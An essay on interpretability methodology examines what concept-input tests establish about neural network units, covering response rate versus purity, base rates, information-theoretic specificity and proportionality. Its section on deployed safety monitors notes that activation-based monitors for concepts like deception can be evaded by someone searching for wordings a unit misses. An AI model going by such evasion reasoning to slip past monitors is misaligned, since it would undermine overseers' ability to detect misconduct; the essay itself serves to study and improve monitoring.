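# Activation on Concept Inputs as Evidence of What a Neural Network Unit Represents

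## What the test shows and which claims are built on it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining what happens inside it. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. One common method is to find a part of the network that becomes active when a certain concept appears in the input, and to name the part after that concept. Researchers named the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the code error feature and the "desperate" vector this way.

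People act on these names. A company that wants to catch its model lying might well start by monitoring a part of the network with "deception" in its name, which makes sense only if the name is right. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features connected with deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They also warned against concluding much from the mere existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without itself lying.

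### Units, labels and the test

A unit is any part of a network whose activation is a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word just as broadly, for any function that takes the network's input and returns one number. The simplest unit is a neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations. Many neurons become active in several unrelated contexts, so researchers have built other units in the hope of finding some that don't.

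Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a network's activations as a few active "features" out of a very large set. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, so nearly all the features are zero for any given input. The largest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is partly a product of the autoencoder. It approximates something in the network, and the approximation can be poor.

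A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. They run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at some layer, and fit a rule that separates the inputs with the concept from those without it. A linear rule defines a direction in the space of activations, and an activation's position along that direction is again a single number.

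A label is a short description of what a unit responds to. When there are millions of features to label, a language model usually writes the descriptions. It reads a handful of texts on which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. Another model then checks whether the description helps predict the feature's activations on new text.

In a concept-input test, a researcher presents inputs that contain a concept and checks whether the unit becomes active. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. Russian and Vietnamese sentences share hardly any characters, so the feature can't be responding to the English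 spelling.

But every one of those sentences was about the bridge, so the check could not show what else the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues found separately that it also responds, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blogger objected that the name gives a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that these do fit the name. Both points can be true, because whether a unit counts as active depends on the threshold, and a name that fits above a high threshold may fit poorly above zero.

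### Four claims

A sentence like "this is the bridge feature" can stand for any of these:

1. The concept makes the unit active.
2. The unit is active mainly for the concept, so that in most cases where it is active the concept is there.
3. The unit is active only for the concept.
4. The model uses the unit as its representation of the concept.

A concept-input test bears directly on the claim that the concept makes the unit active. The other claims need evidence that the test doesn't supply, and each needs more than the one before it. But a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a unit could be active only for a concept and still miss most instances of it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that had activated a feature, and counted how often the feature responded. Among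 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't explain this, since human raters found 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might likewise respond to only an arbitrary portion of harmful requests.

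The claim about use is different because it concerns what the rest of the network does with the unit. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Some brain area carries information about ripeness and influences the decision. Its activity may also spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. A scientist who recorded from the neighbouring area would find that its activity tracks ripeness, perhaps very well, but would be wrong to call it the brain's representation of ripeness. Pohl and colleagues conclude that researchers have to establish use causally, ideally by intervening on the response itself.

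Philosophers have set out further conditions for the claim that a unit represents a concept. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* argues that a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, when the system uses that information to perform its task, and when the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If the model has a unit for verbs, that unit is active on a noun here, as one would expect when a working representation is in error. So a unit may fail the "only" claim and still be the model's representation of the concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain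 nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying the criteria to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general.

Careful researchers distinguish what a feature activates on from how it affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They noted that these results supported only the claim that the feature activates on bugs, and that testing whether it controls behaviour required different experiments. In one such experiment, they forced the feature to a high value on code without a bug, and the model made up an error message.

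More recent work has the same mixture of evidence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. The resulting "emotion vector" is built from concept inputs, so we should expect it to respond to them. They also searched a large collection of other documents and confirmed that the passages with the strongest activations showed the right emotion, though these are not a representative sample of all the passages on which a vector is active. When they added the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, the model's preference for that activity increased. This is evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, and it supports the word "representation"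 better than concept inputs alone would have. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still carry some quirks of the stories.

Published wording is often looser than that. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the strength of the method and the strength of the verb. "Activates on" is at the bottom of their scale, with verbs that report a correlation, and "represents" is at the top. They found that 53.5% of the claims can be read as claiming more than the method supports. This figure is uncertain because language models did the grading and agreed with each other only moderately, and it falls to 47% if some of the phrasing is treated as convention. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, and that the underlying findings may be sound.

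Labels are even less specific, because a phrase of three or four words has no verb to state how the feature relates to the concept. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats a label that names some content as an implicit prediction that the feature will respond to that content in any language, script or wording. The study counts how often features fail to activate when a sentence keeps its meaning but changes its form. This tests whether the concept activates the feature, and a feature could pass while also responding to many other things. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs its labelling model to include a specific name in the label if the name recurs "even in a minority" of the activations. A feature labelled with a person's name may therefore be active mostly on other content, even if the labelling model followed its instructions correctly.

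A label also does not predict what the unit does to the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". When the feature was forced on at three different strengths, the model correctly described American robins, although the label would lead one to expect it to talk about pigeons.

### Three senses of "sufficient"

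The word "sufficient" can describe a cause or a body of evidence, and it is easy to confuse the two. Burning toast is sufficient to set off a smoke alarm, and the alarm is sufficient to get people out of the building. But a hundred successful trials with toast are not sufficient evidence that the alarm detects toast specifically.

Interpretability researchers use "sufficient" in three senses. A concept can be sufficient for a unit's activation, meaning that the unit activates whenever the concept is in the input. The concept-input test checks this only for the inputs the researcher tried. An activation can be sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that forcing the unit on changes the output. Joshi and colleagues discuss this sense and object that researchers who change a behaviour by altering a component tend to call that component "the" mechanism, when other pathways might produce the same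 behaviour without it. A test can also be sufficient as evidence for a claim. Oikarinen and colleagues use this sense when they describe their checks on scoring methods as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

A test can show that a concept is sufficient to activate a unit without showing that the unit is active mainly for that concept. The second claim depends on numbers that the test may not include.

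### The same unit at 99% and at 8.7%

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A researcher tests a unit on 100 inputs that contain a concept and 100 that don't. The unit fires on 95 of the inputs with the concept and 1 of those without.

The unit's response rate, P(active given concept), is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. Here it is 95%. Its purity, P(concept given active), is the share of its activations that occur when the concept is present. The concept was present for 95 of the unit's 96 activations, so its purity is 99%. It seems safe to conclude from these figures that the unit is active mainly for the concept, and a reader may be tempted to conclude that it is active only for the concept.

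In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, of which 100 contain the concept, a unit with the same firing rates as before would fire on 95 of those 100 and on 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 passages. The concept is present in only 95 of these 1,094 activations, so purity is 8.7%.

Nothing about the unit has changed. The concept was in half the inputs of the balanced test and is in one passage in a thousand here. Write r for the response rate, f for the rate at which the unit fires when the concept is absent, and b for the share of inputs that contain the concept. Then

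purity = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a unit activates on 95% of inputs that contain the concept (r = 0.95) and 1% of those that don't (f = 0.01). Its purity, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, is 99% when half of all inputs contain the concept (b = 0.5) but 8.7% when one in a thousand does (b = 0.001). The researcher chooses b in a balanced test, so the high purity is partly a result of that choice.

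For the "mainly" claim to hold in ordinary text, the unit must fire on fewer than 95 of the 99,900 passages without the concept, a rate just under 0.1%. To keep its 99% purity, it could fire on only about one. A hundred inputs without the concept are far too few to tell these cases apart. A unit that fires on 1% of such inputs has about a 37% chance of firing on none of the 100, so a unit can get a perfect score on the balanced test and still have a purity below 10% in ordinary text.

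The example assumes that the 1% carries over from the test to ordinary text, and it may not. If the researcher's 100 inputs were hard negatives, which resemble the concept's inputs in wording, topic or appearance but lack the concept, the unit might fire less often on ordinary passages, and its purity would be higher than 8.7%. If the 100 inputs were easy, its purity could be lower.

### A clash of names

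Response rate and purity have older names, recall and precision, but papers disagree about which is which. If the unit is treated as a detector for the concept, the response rate is recall and purity is precision. Oikarinen and colleagues reverse the names because they test how well a label predicts the unit's activations. They treat the activations as the ground truth, so a label that covers all of them has full recall. They call this choice arbitrary and note that other papers make the opposite one, which has left the field with conflicting definitions.

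One of their small examples shows how this could mislead. It has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" gets a recall of 1, because every picture that activated the neuron contains an animal. A reader who thinks of the neuron as a detector would conclude from this recall that it responds to every animal, when it responds to only three of the six.

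The term "specificity" is even more confusing. In medical testing, it means the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. The equivalent for a unit is how often it stays inactive when the concept is absent. But Templeton and colleagues use the word to mean purity, so two researchers could correctly report specificities of 99% and 8.7% for the same unit on the 100,000 passages above.

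| Quantity | Balanced test | Ordinary text | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate, P(active given concept) | 95% | 95% | recall, sensitivity, precision |
| Purity, P(concept given active) | 99% | 8.7% | precision, specificity, recall |
| Silence when the concept is absent, P(inactive given no concept) | 99% | 99% | specificity, true negative rate |

Pohl and colleagues give "specificity" another meaning, the share of the variation in a response that the concept accounts for, and they warn readers not to confuse it with the true negative rate. Philosophers of causation use "causal specificity" to mean how closely the states of a cause match distinct states of its effect. Counting hits and false alarms at a single threshold cannot measure this.

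## Causal specificity: how closely a unit's states match the concept's

A concept-input test is a causal experiment in which the researcher changes the input and looks for a change in the unit. The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed alongside computer scientists such as Judea Pearl, explains what such an experiment can establish. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat, 2021) reduces the account to a minimal criterion: C is a cause of E if at least one ideal intervention on C changes the value of E. Here C is the concept, which is present in the input or absent, and E is the unit, which is active or inactive.

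The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for an ideal intervention on C with respect to E. The intervention alone must determine the value of C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C. It must not be caused by anything that affects E by such a route. And it must leave E's other causes unchanged. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they get better because they expect to. Giving the drug breaks the second condition, because it caused their recovery through their expectations and not through the drug itself.

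An input that contains a concept also contains other features that a unit might respond to. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge also has place names, capital letters and perhaps the tone of an encyclopedia. If it does have that tone, a unit that responds to encyclopedic tone will activate whether or not the passage mentions the bridge. A well-controlled test therefore changes the concept and keeps as much of the rest as it can, for example by replacing the bridge with a town hall in the same sentence. Researchers can run the same network on both versions from exactly the same starting point. But they can't remove a concept from a text without changing some of the words, so they need to try several wordings (or several languages, as Templeton and colleagues did) before they can rule out the words themselves as the cause.

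If a researcher does all this and the unit switches on with the bridge and off without it, the test meets the minimal criterion, and the concept causes the unit to be active. One good pair of sentences would have been enough, because the criterion requires only one intervention that makes a difference. A unit that also switches on for Alcatraz, fog and suspension cables therefore meets it for each of those as well. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, illustrates the general problem with a match. Striking the match and the presence of oxygen both cause it to light, and the minimal criterion gives no reason to prefer either cause. To distinguish among causes, we need further properties, such as specificity.

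### Dials, switches and enzymes

Woodward distinguished two things people mean when they call a cause specific. One is range of influence. A radio's tuning dial has a much larger range of influence than its on/off switch, because the dial's many positions bring in many different stations, while the switch only determines whether you hear anything.

The other is one-to-one specificity. An enzyme that binds a single substrate (the molecule it acts on) is more specific in this sense than one that binds several. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, whose relationship is not one-to-one because smoking also causes heart disease and asbestos also causes lung cancer.

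Someone who calls a unit "only about the bridge" is claiming half of one-to-one specificity, namely that nothing else activates the unit. The label could still be right even if the bridge activated a thousand other units.

Range of influence matters for claims about whether a unit represents the degree of a concept or only its presence. A unit for anger might be on whenever a character is angry, or its activation might rise as the character goes from irritation to fury. A test that compares angry texts with calm ones can't distinguish these, because it gives the concept only two states. If the researcher also records only whether the unit is active, any unit will appear to have just two states.

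It is also unclear how specific a switch is. Its two positions match its two outcomes one-to-one, but two is the smallest number of states a cause can have. Ferreira Ruiz argues that this puzzle arises even within the idea of range of influence, because that idea combines "repertoire", the number of states the cause and effect have, with "connectedness", how well those states match. Neither implies the other, so a switch is either barely or maximally specific, depending on which component you care about. A perfect score on a concept-input test is likewise a perfect match between very few states.

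### Measuring the match in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put numbers on this using information theory. The starting point is entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the variable's possible values, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question is enough to learn the result, and two fair flips have 2 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because the result is almost certain.

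The next step is to see how much of the uncertainty about the effect goes away when somebody sets the cause. The expression H(E|Ĉ) stands for the uncertainty that remains about E, on average, once an intervention has fixed the value of C. The hat on the C marks the intervention. The difference is called mutual causal information:

I(E;Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

A dial with 20 equally likely positions and a different station at each carries 4.3 bits about what you hear. A switch carries 1 bit if on and off are equally likely. In both cases the measure behaves like range of influence, which is how Bourrat interprets it.

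The measure in bits is hard to interpret when the match is imperfect. Ferreira Ruiz imagines a 20-position dial on which 12 positions bring in the same programme of Genesis songs, three bring in the same country music, and the remaining five each bring in something different. If all positions are equally likely, this dial carries 1.93 bits, while a small dial with four positions and four stations carries 2 bits. The larger dial scores slightly lower even though it offers seven programmes rather than four, because most of its positions are redundant. The number of bits depends on both repertoire and connectedness, so you can't recover either one from it.

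Bourrat shows the same thing with two strains of bacteria. In the first strain, a gene has four variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two variants, one of which makes them resistant. If the variants are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But swapping one variant for another at random changes the outcome two times in three in the first strain and every time in the second.

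To capture this difference, Bourrat proposes a quantity called variation of information, which adds up the uncertainty left over in each direction:

VI(E;Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the cause when you know the effect. The sum is zero for a perfect one-to-one match, as in the strain with two variants, and 1 bit for the strain with four, since knowing that the bacteria are resistant still leaves two possible variants. To compare two imperfect relationships, Bourrat first divides each sum by the joint entropy, which is the uncertainty about cause and effect together. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match.

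Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, distinguish the two directions. They divide the mutual causal information by the entropy of the effect to get the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes, which they take to measure how much control the cause gives over the effect. They also divide it by the entropy of the cause to get the share of the uncertainty about the cause that observing the effect removes. (Dividing by the joint entropy gives their measure of proportionality.) They call the first two ratios the specificity of the cause and the specificity of the effect, respectively, but Bourrat reverses the names, so I/H(unit) and I/H(concept) are less ambiguous here.

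### The 95-and-1% unit in bits

The invented unit is active on 95% of inputs with the concept and 1% of inputs without it. We again assume that one passage in a thousand contains the concept.

1. The unit is active on 0.001 × 95% + 0.999 × 1% of passages, or 1.094%. The entropy of a variable with those odds is 0.0870 bits, so this is the uncertainty about the unit before anyone sets the concept.
2. With the concept present, the unit is active 95% of the time, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. With the concept absent, it is active 1% of the time, which leaves 0.0808 bits. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.001 × 0.286 + 0.999 × 0.0808 = 0.0810 bits.
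3. The mutual causal information is the difference, 0.0870 − 0.0810, or about 0.0060 bits.
4. The uncertainty about the concept itself, at one in a thousand, is 0.0114 bits. So I/H(unit) is 0.0060/0.0870, or about 0.07, and I/H(concept) is 0.0060/0.0114, or about 0.52.

The same steps give very different results when the concept is more common:

| Share of passages with the concept | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
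|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual causal information, in bits | 0.815 | 0.055 | 0.0060 |
| I/H(unit) | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| I/H(concept) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Variation of information, in bits | 0.368 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Variation of information, normalised | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

These figures assume that an experimenter inserts the concept at random into one passage in a thousand and changes nothing else, and that the unit keeps its two firing rates. Gebharter and Eronen make a similar choice when they take the probabilities from the situation before the intervention. Counting passages in ordinary text would measure how well the unit's state predicts the concept, whether or not the concept causes that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both, although moving the needle by hand does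 nothing to the weather. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge often mention fog, so in ordinary text a fog unit would carry some information about the bridge even if adding the bridge to a passage never activated it.

The number of bits in the last column is tiny, mostly because the concept is rare. Even a perfect unit, active on every passage with the concept and no others, would carry only 0.0114 bits. The ratios are more useful. An I/H(unit) of 0.07 means that knowing whether the concept is present removes only 7% of the uncertainty about whether the unit is active. Most of that uncertainty is about which passages without the concept will activate the unit.

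The much higher I/H(concept) of 0.52 could mislead readers into thinking the unit is a good detector. It is high partly because an inactive unit nearly rules the concept out, leaving a chance of about one in 20,000. An active unit raises the chance of the concept from 0.1% to 8.7%, which is useful to know, but it also raises the uncertainty about whether the concept is present from 0.011 bits to 0.43 bits. Activations are too rare to lower the ratio much, because it averages over all passages, but a safety team that reads every flagged passage will spend its time on those activations.

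The raw variation of information is also misleading. It falls from 0.368 bits to 0.086 as the concept gets rarer because there is less uncertainty in total, not because the unit comes closer to a one-to-one match in ordinary text. A dead unit, which never fires, would get an even better score of 0.0114 bits. Normalising corrects this and gives the dead unit a 1, the worst possible score.

A second invented unit also responds to 95% of inputs with the concept but fires on only 0.01% of those without it. The two units score similarly in a balanced test, with an I/H(unit) of 0.82 for the first and 0.86 for the second. When one passage in a thousand contains the concept, the figures are 0.07 and 0.85. The researcher would need a few hundred inputs without the concept to tell the units apart. On 500 such inputs, the first unit would fire about five times and the second almost certainly not at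 all.

None of these measures corresponds exactly to the claim that a unit is active only for a concept. That claim is true of a unit that never fires without the concept but misses half of its instances. Yet if the concept occurs in one passage in a thousand, this unit's I/H(concept) is 0.46, lower than the 0.52 of the original unit, whose purity is 8.7%. Misses and false alarms both lower the two ratios, so a middling value could come from either. When the concept and the unit each have two states, the response rate and the purity are easier to interpret, and wanting a single number is a poor reason to replace them.

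### Concepts with more than two states

The information measures are more useful when there are more states to match. Suppose a researcher gives a network equal numbers of programs with no bug, a minor bug and a serious bug. One unit has the same activation for both kinds of bug. Another has a low activation for minor bugs and a high one for serious bugs. Both respond to every program with a bug and to none without, so they have the same response rate and the same purity. But the first unit carries 0.92 bits of information about the state of the program, and the second carries 1.58.

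Bourrat notes, however, that information theory is not well suited to variables whose values have an order or a size, because it treats the values only as labels. A unit with a high activation for minor bugs and a low one for serious bugs would also carry 1.58 bits. So would a unit that was inactive for minor bugs, slightly active for correct programs and very active for serious bugs, though few people would say it represents how serious a bug is. A researcher who claims that a unit tracks the degree of something has to check the order separately.

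The results also depend on how the researcher divides the cause into states. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, other San Francisco landmarks, monuments elsewhere, and cooking. A unit is always active on the first three topics and never on cooking. If the cause has two states, bridge or no bridge, I/H(unit) is 0.15, because the unit may or may not be active when a text is not about the bridge. If the cause has four states, one for each topic, I/H(unit) is 1, because the topic determines whether the unit is active.

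The second figure is correct, but it shows only that the topic determines the unit's activity, not that the unit is specific to the bridge. The match is poor in the other direction. When the unit is active, the topic could be any of three, and I/H(concept), with topic as the cause, is 0.41. A researcher who reports a high specificity therefore has to specify both the ratio and the list of alternatives.

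### The fly gene

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. The three columns for the invented unit illustrate this, since only the frequency of the concept differs between them. Philosophers of biology have argued over which distribution to use for DNA, and their disagreement applies well to units too.

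A cell needs many things to make a protein, including a DNA sequence and the machinery that reads it. Biologists usually give the DNA a special place in their explanations, and some philosophers have tried to justify this by arguing that DNA is the more specific cause. Griffiths and colleagues tested this idea on a fruit fly gene called DSCAM. Before a cell can use its copy of the gene, it cuts out some pieces and joins the rest, a process called splicing. By keeping different pieces, cells can make 38,016 different proteins from this gene. If the variants are equally likely, splicing carries 15.2 bits about which protein results. The DNA carries 0 bits, because the neurons in one fly's brain all have the same DSCAM sequence, so it can't account for differences between their proteins.

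That is an extreme case. The two corresponding human genes have three splice variants each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. A whole class of vertebrate cell adhesion molecules, with about 100 genes and 150 splice variants for each, gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 bits for DNA.

Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that actual variation is the wrong thing to measure because it depends heavily on the population chosen and how common each variant is in it, which makes causes hard to compare across contexts. Griffiths and colleagues had no data on how common the DSCAM splice variants are, so they treated them as equally likely. 15.2 bits is therefore the most that splicing among those variants could carry, and the true figure for a real brain is probably lower.

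Counting every possible state, on the other hand, would make almost anything look like a highly specific cause. For example, Weber imagines splicing enzymes that change which sequences they recognise after every cut. These enzymes could make a vast number of proteins from one gene, and no law of physics forbids them, but nothing like this happens in a cell.

Weber's own proposal is to count only relevant variation, meaning the states that "biologically normal" interventions could produce. These interventions have a non-negligible probability of occurring naturally and leave the rest of the organism working normally. Point mutations, which change a single letter of DNA, qualify. For a protein of 333 amino acids, allowing every possible sequence would give the DNA about 1,439 bits (Weber's figure is 1,441.6). Weber's argument doesn't need that much variation. Allowing just two amino acid changes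 anywhere in the protein gives 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of places and 20² combinations of amino acids, or about 24.4 bits, which is well above the 15.2 for splicing.

Griffiths and colleagues answered this kind of argument by saying that the splicing machinery also changes as species evolve, so if we let the DNA vary beyond what we see in a population, we should do the same for splicing. Weber agrees that the same rule must apply to both but denies that it helps the case for splicing. Splicing enzymes recognize particular signals in the gene's copy. If the enzymes changed and the copy stayed the same, they would no longer recognize any signals, so splicing would stop and no new variants would appear. Weber also points out that two mutations can occur within a few generations, so the comparison doesn't depend on evolutionary timescales.

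This reasoning about mechanism seems persuasive to me as far as the possible variation goes. But the figures of 0 and 24.4 bits are relevant to different questions. Mutations that might have happened in a fly's ancestors don't help explain why two of its neurons have different DSCAM proteins, though they reveal a lot about what could have given the fly a different protein altogether. Ferreira Ruiz observes that the two sides used the same measure to reach opposite conclusions, and traces this to their choices about the range of variation and what counts as the DNA variable. More biological detail won't settle a disagreement about those choices.

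### Which inputs should count for a deployed unit

A company that wants to use a unit as a monitor could likewise consider all possible inputs, only those it receives, or some relevant range in between.

Using all possible inputs is the least promising option, because nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish, and a unit's behavior on gibberish is about as irrelevant as Weber's imaginary enzymes. A related but more sensible approach is a balanced test, which makes the concept's two states equally likely, as Bourrat does for causes in general, so that neither is privileged. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the concept can influence the unit, but it doesn't measure how often the concept will be absent when the unit activates.

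Weber's worry about populations applies fully to false alarms, so the company needs to know how often each kind of passage actually occurs. Suppose a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge is also active on a fifth of travel passages that don't mention the bridge, and on no other passages without it. If one in a thousand of the passages without the bridge is about travel, the unit's false alarm rate is 0.02%. On a travel company's website, where one in ten might be, the rate is 2%. With a response rate of 95% and the bridge in one passage in a thousand, purity would be 83% in the first case and under 5% on the travel site. The bridge would presumably come up more often on the travel site, which would raise purity there a little. A figure for purity or specificity from one service may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same network and unit.

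Actual frequencies are also useless for concepts that haven't come up yet. If a month of traffic contains no request for help with a chemical weapon, the concept has zero entropy in that month, like the DNA in the fly's brain. Every unit carries 0 bits about it, including a unit that would have caught every such request, and I/H(concept) becomes zero divided by zero. The company can learn something about the monitor's false alarms from that month, but not whether it would catch a real request.

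This is a good reason to borrow Weber's idea of relevant variation and to include inputs that could plausibly turn up, even if they haven't yet. For a safety monitor, those inputs have to include more than ordinary users would write, because someone trying to get past the monitor may search for a wording that the unit misses. That search can make a wording likely even if it is very unlikely in normal traffic. Weber's condition that a change could occur naturally would therefore leave out too much here.

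But once the company has used a relevant range to choose which inputs to include, it still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Weber's calculation weights all the mutants equally, which is fine for showing that DNA could make a great many differences. Equal weighting would be a bad way to estimate how many alarms a reviewer will have to read each day, because a common harmless topic would count no more than a rare one.

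Estimating false alarms and estimating misses require different sets of inputs. A researcher can estimate false alarms by sampling inputs without the concept at the rates expected in deployment. They can estimate misses by constructing inputs with the concept, including rare and evasive ones, because waiting for such inputs to arrive would take too long. If they report the two firing rates separately and describe where each set of inputs came from, a reader interested in a different service can calculate the purity or the information using the concept's frequency in that service. The reader can't do this with a single specificity score reported without its input distribution. Even with separate rates, the response rate and the false alarm rate won't carry over perfectly, because the mix of inputs behind each will also change.

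## Proportionality: whether the label is too narrow or too broad

Measures of specificity take the description of the cause as given. The unit that was active on the bridge, other landmarks and monuments scored 0.15 when the researcher described the cause as "bridge or no bridge", and 1 when the researcher listed four topics. Philosophers have a separate criterion for choosing between such descriptions, called proportionality, which requires the description of a cause to be neither too narrow nor too broad for its effect.

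The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The best explanation seems to be that the target was red. "Scarlet" seems too narrow, since she would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" would be too broad, since she would have ignored blue.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo says a cause is proportional to its effect when nothing less would have produced the effect and nothing more was needed. Yablo makes this precise with the idea of screening off. Candidate cause x screens off candidate y if the effect would still have happened with x and without y. Red screens off scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. Coloured does not screen off red, because the pigeon would not have pecked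 at a coloured target that wasn't red. A proportional cause screens off every narrower version of itself, and no broader version screens it off.

Yablo wanted to show that a pain can cause a wince even though an exact brain state accompanies the pain. If the person would still have winced with a slightly different brain state, the pain is the more proportional cause.

Researchers who label a unit must decide how general the label should be, much as someone who has seen the pigeon peck at scarlet must decide how to describe what she pecks at. For the code error feature that Templeton and colleagues studied, "misspelled Python variable" would be too narrow because other bugs also activate the feature, and "mistakes" would be too broad because typos in prose do not.

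Yablo compares a cause only with broader and narrower versions of itself. He rejects a stronger principle, which he calls superproportionality, that would let any candidate rule out any other. If each candidate were as likely as not to screen off each of the others, two candidates would both be ruled out 56% of the time, and five candidates would all be ruled out 98% of the time. The stronger principle would be unusable for neural networks. The activations in the layer just before a unit determine what the unit does, so they screen off everything in the input, and no concept in a text could count as the cause of the unit's activity.

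### Falsity and omission

Woodward later recast the idea in the short essay *Proportionality*, which distinguishes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. The first is falsity, or claiming a dependence that does not exist. "She pecked because it was coloured" implies that she would peck at blue targets, and she wouldn't. The second is omission, or leaving out a dependence that does exist. "She pecked because it was scarlet" leaves out that she would also have pecked at other reds.

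Ordinary interventionist requirements already rule out false claims, so proportionality adds a requirement about what a claim omits. Omission comes in degrees, since "scarlet" leaves out more than "scarlet or crimson" does. Woodward (2021, Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*) concludes that a claim can be true without being proportional. Greater proportionality is a reason to prefer one true claim to another, but other considerations can outweigh it.

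The label "deception" on a unit would be false if some kinds of deception left the unit inactive, and it would omit something if other things also activated the unit.

### What a concept-input test can catch

A concept-input test is a good way to find out that a label is too broad, because the unit will stay inactive on some of the deceptive texts. But this works only if the texts cover the whole concept. Suppose a unit responds only when a character tells an outright lie in dialogue. If a researcher wrote every deceptive text as a dialogue with a liar, the unit would respond to all of them, and the researcher would not learn that it misses forged invoices and misleading statements that are literally true. Similarly, someone who tested the pigeon only with red targets could conclude that she pecks at targets of any colour.

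Testing a unit only on deceptive texts, however many, cannot show that the label "deception" leaves out other inputs that activate it. If the unit is also active on fiction, the researcher can discover this only by testing it on fiction. Similarly, showing the pigeon only scarlet targets cannot reveal that it also pecks at crimson ones.

Most concept-input tests include some inputs without the concept, so they can find omission, but whether they do depends on which inputs those are. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives a version of the pigeon case in which the target has only two possible colours, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Because the match is one-to-one, "scarlet" satisfies the definition of proportionality that Woodward was using at the time, although it is still too narrow. A test that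 compares deception only with plain statement has the same problem if the unit also responds to fiction. Picking the other inputs at random would help, but mainly with common triggers. If a trigger appears in one in a thousand texts, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time.

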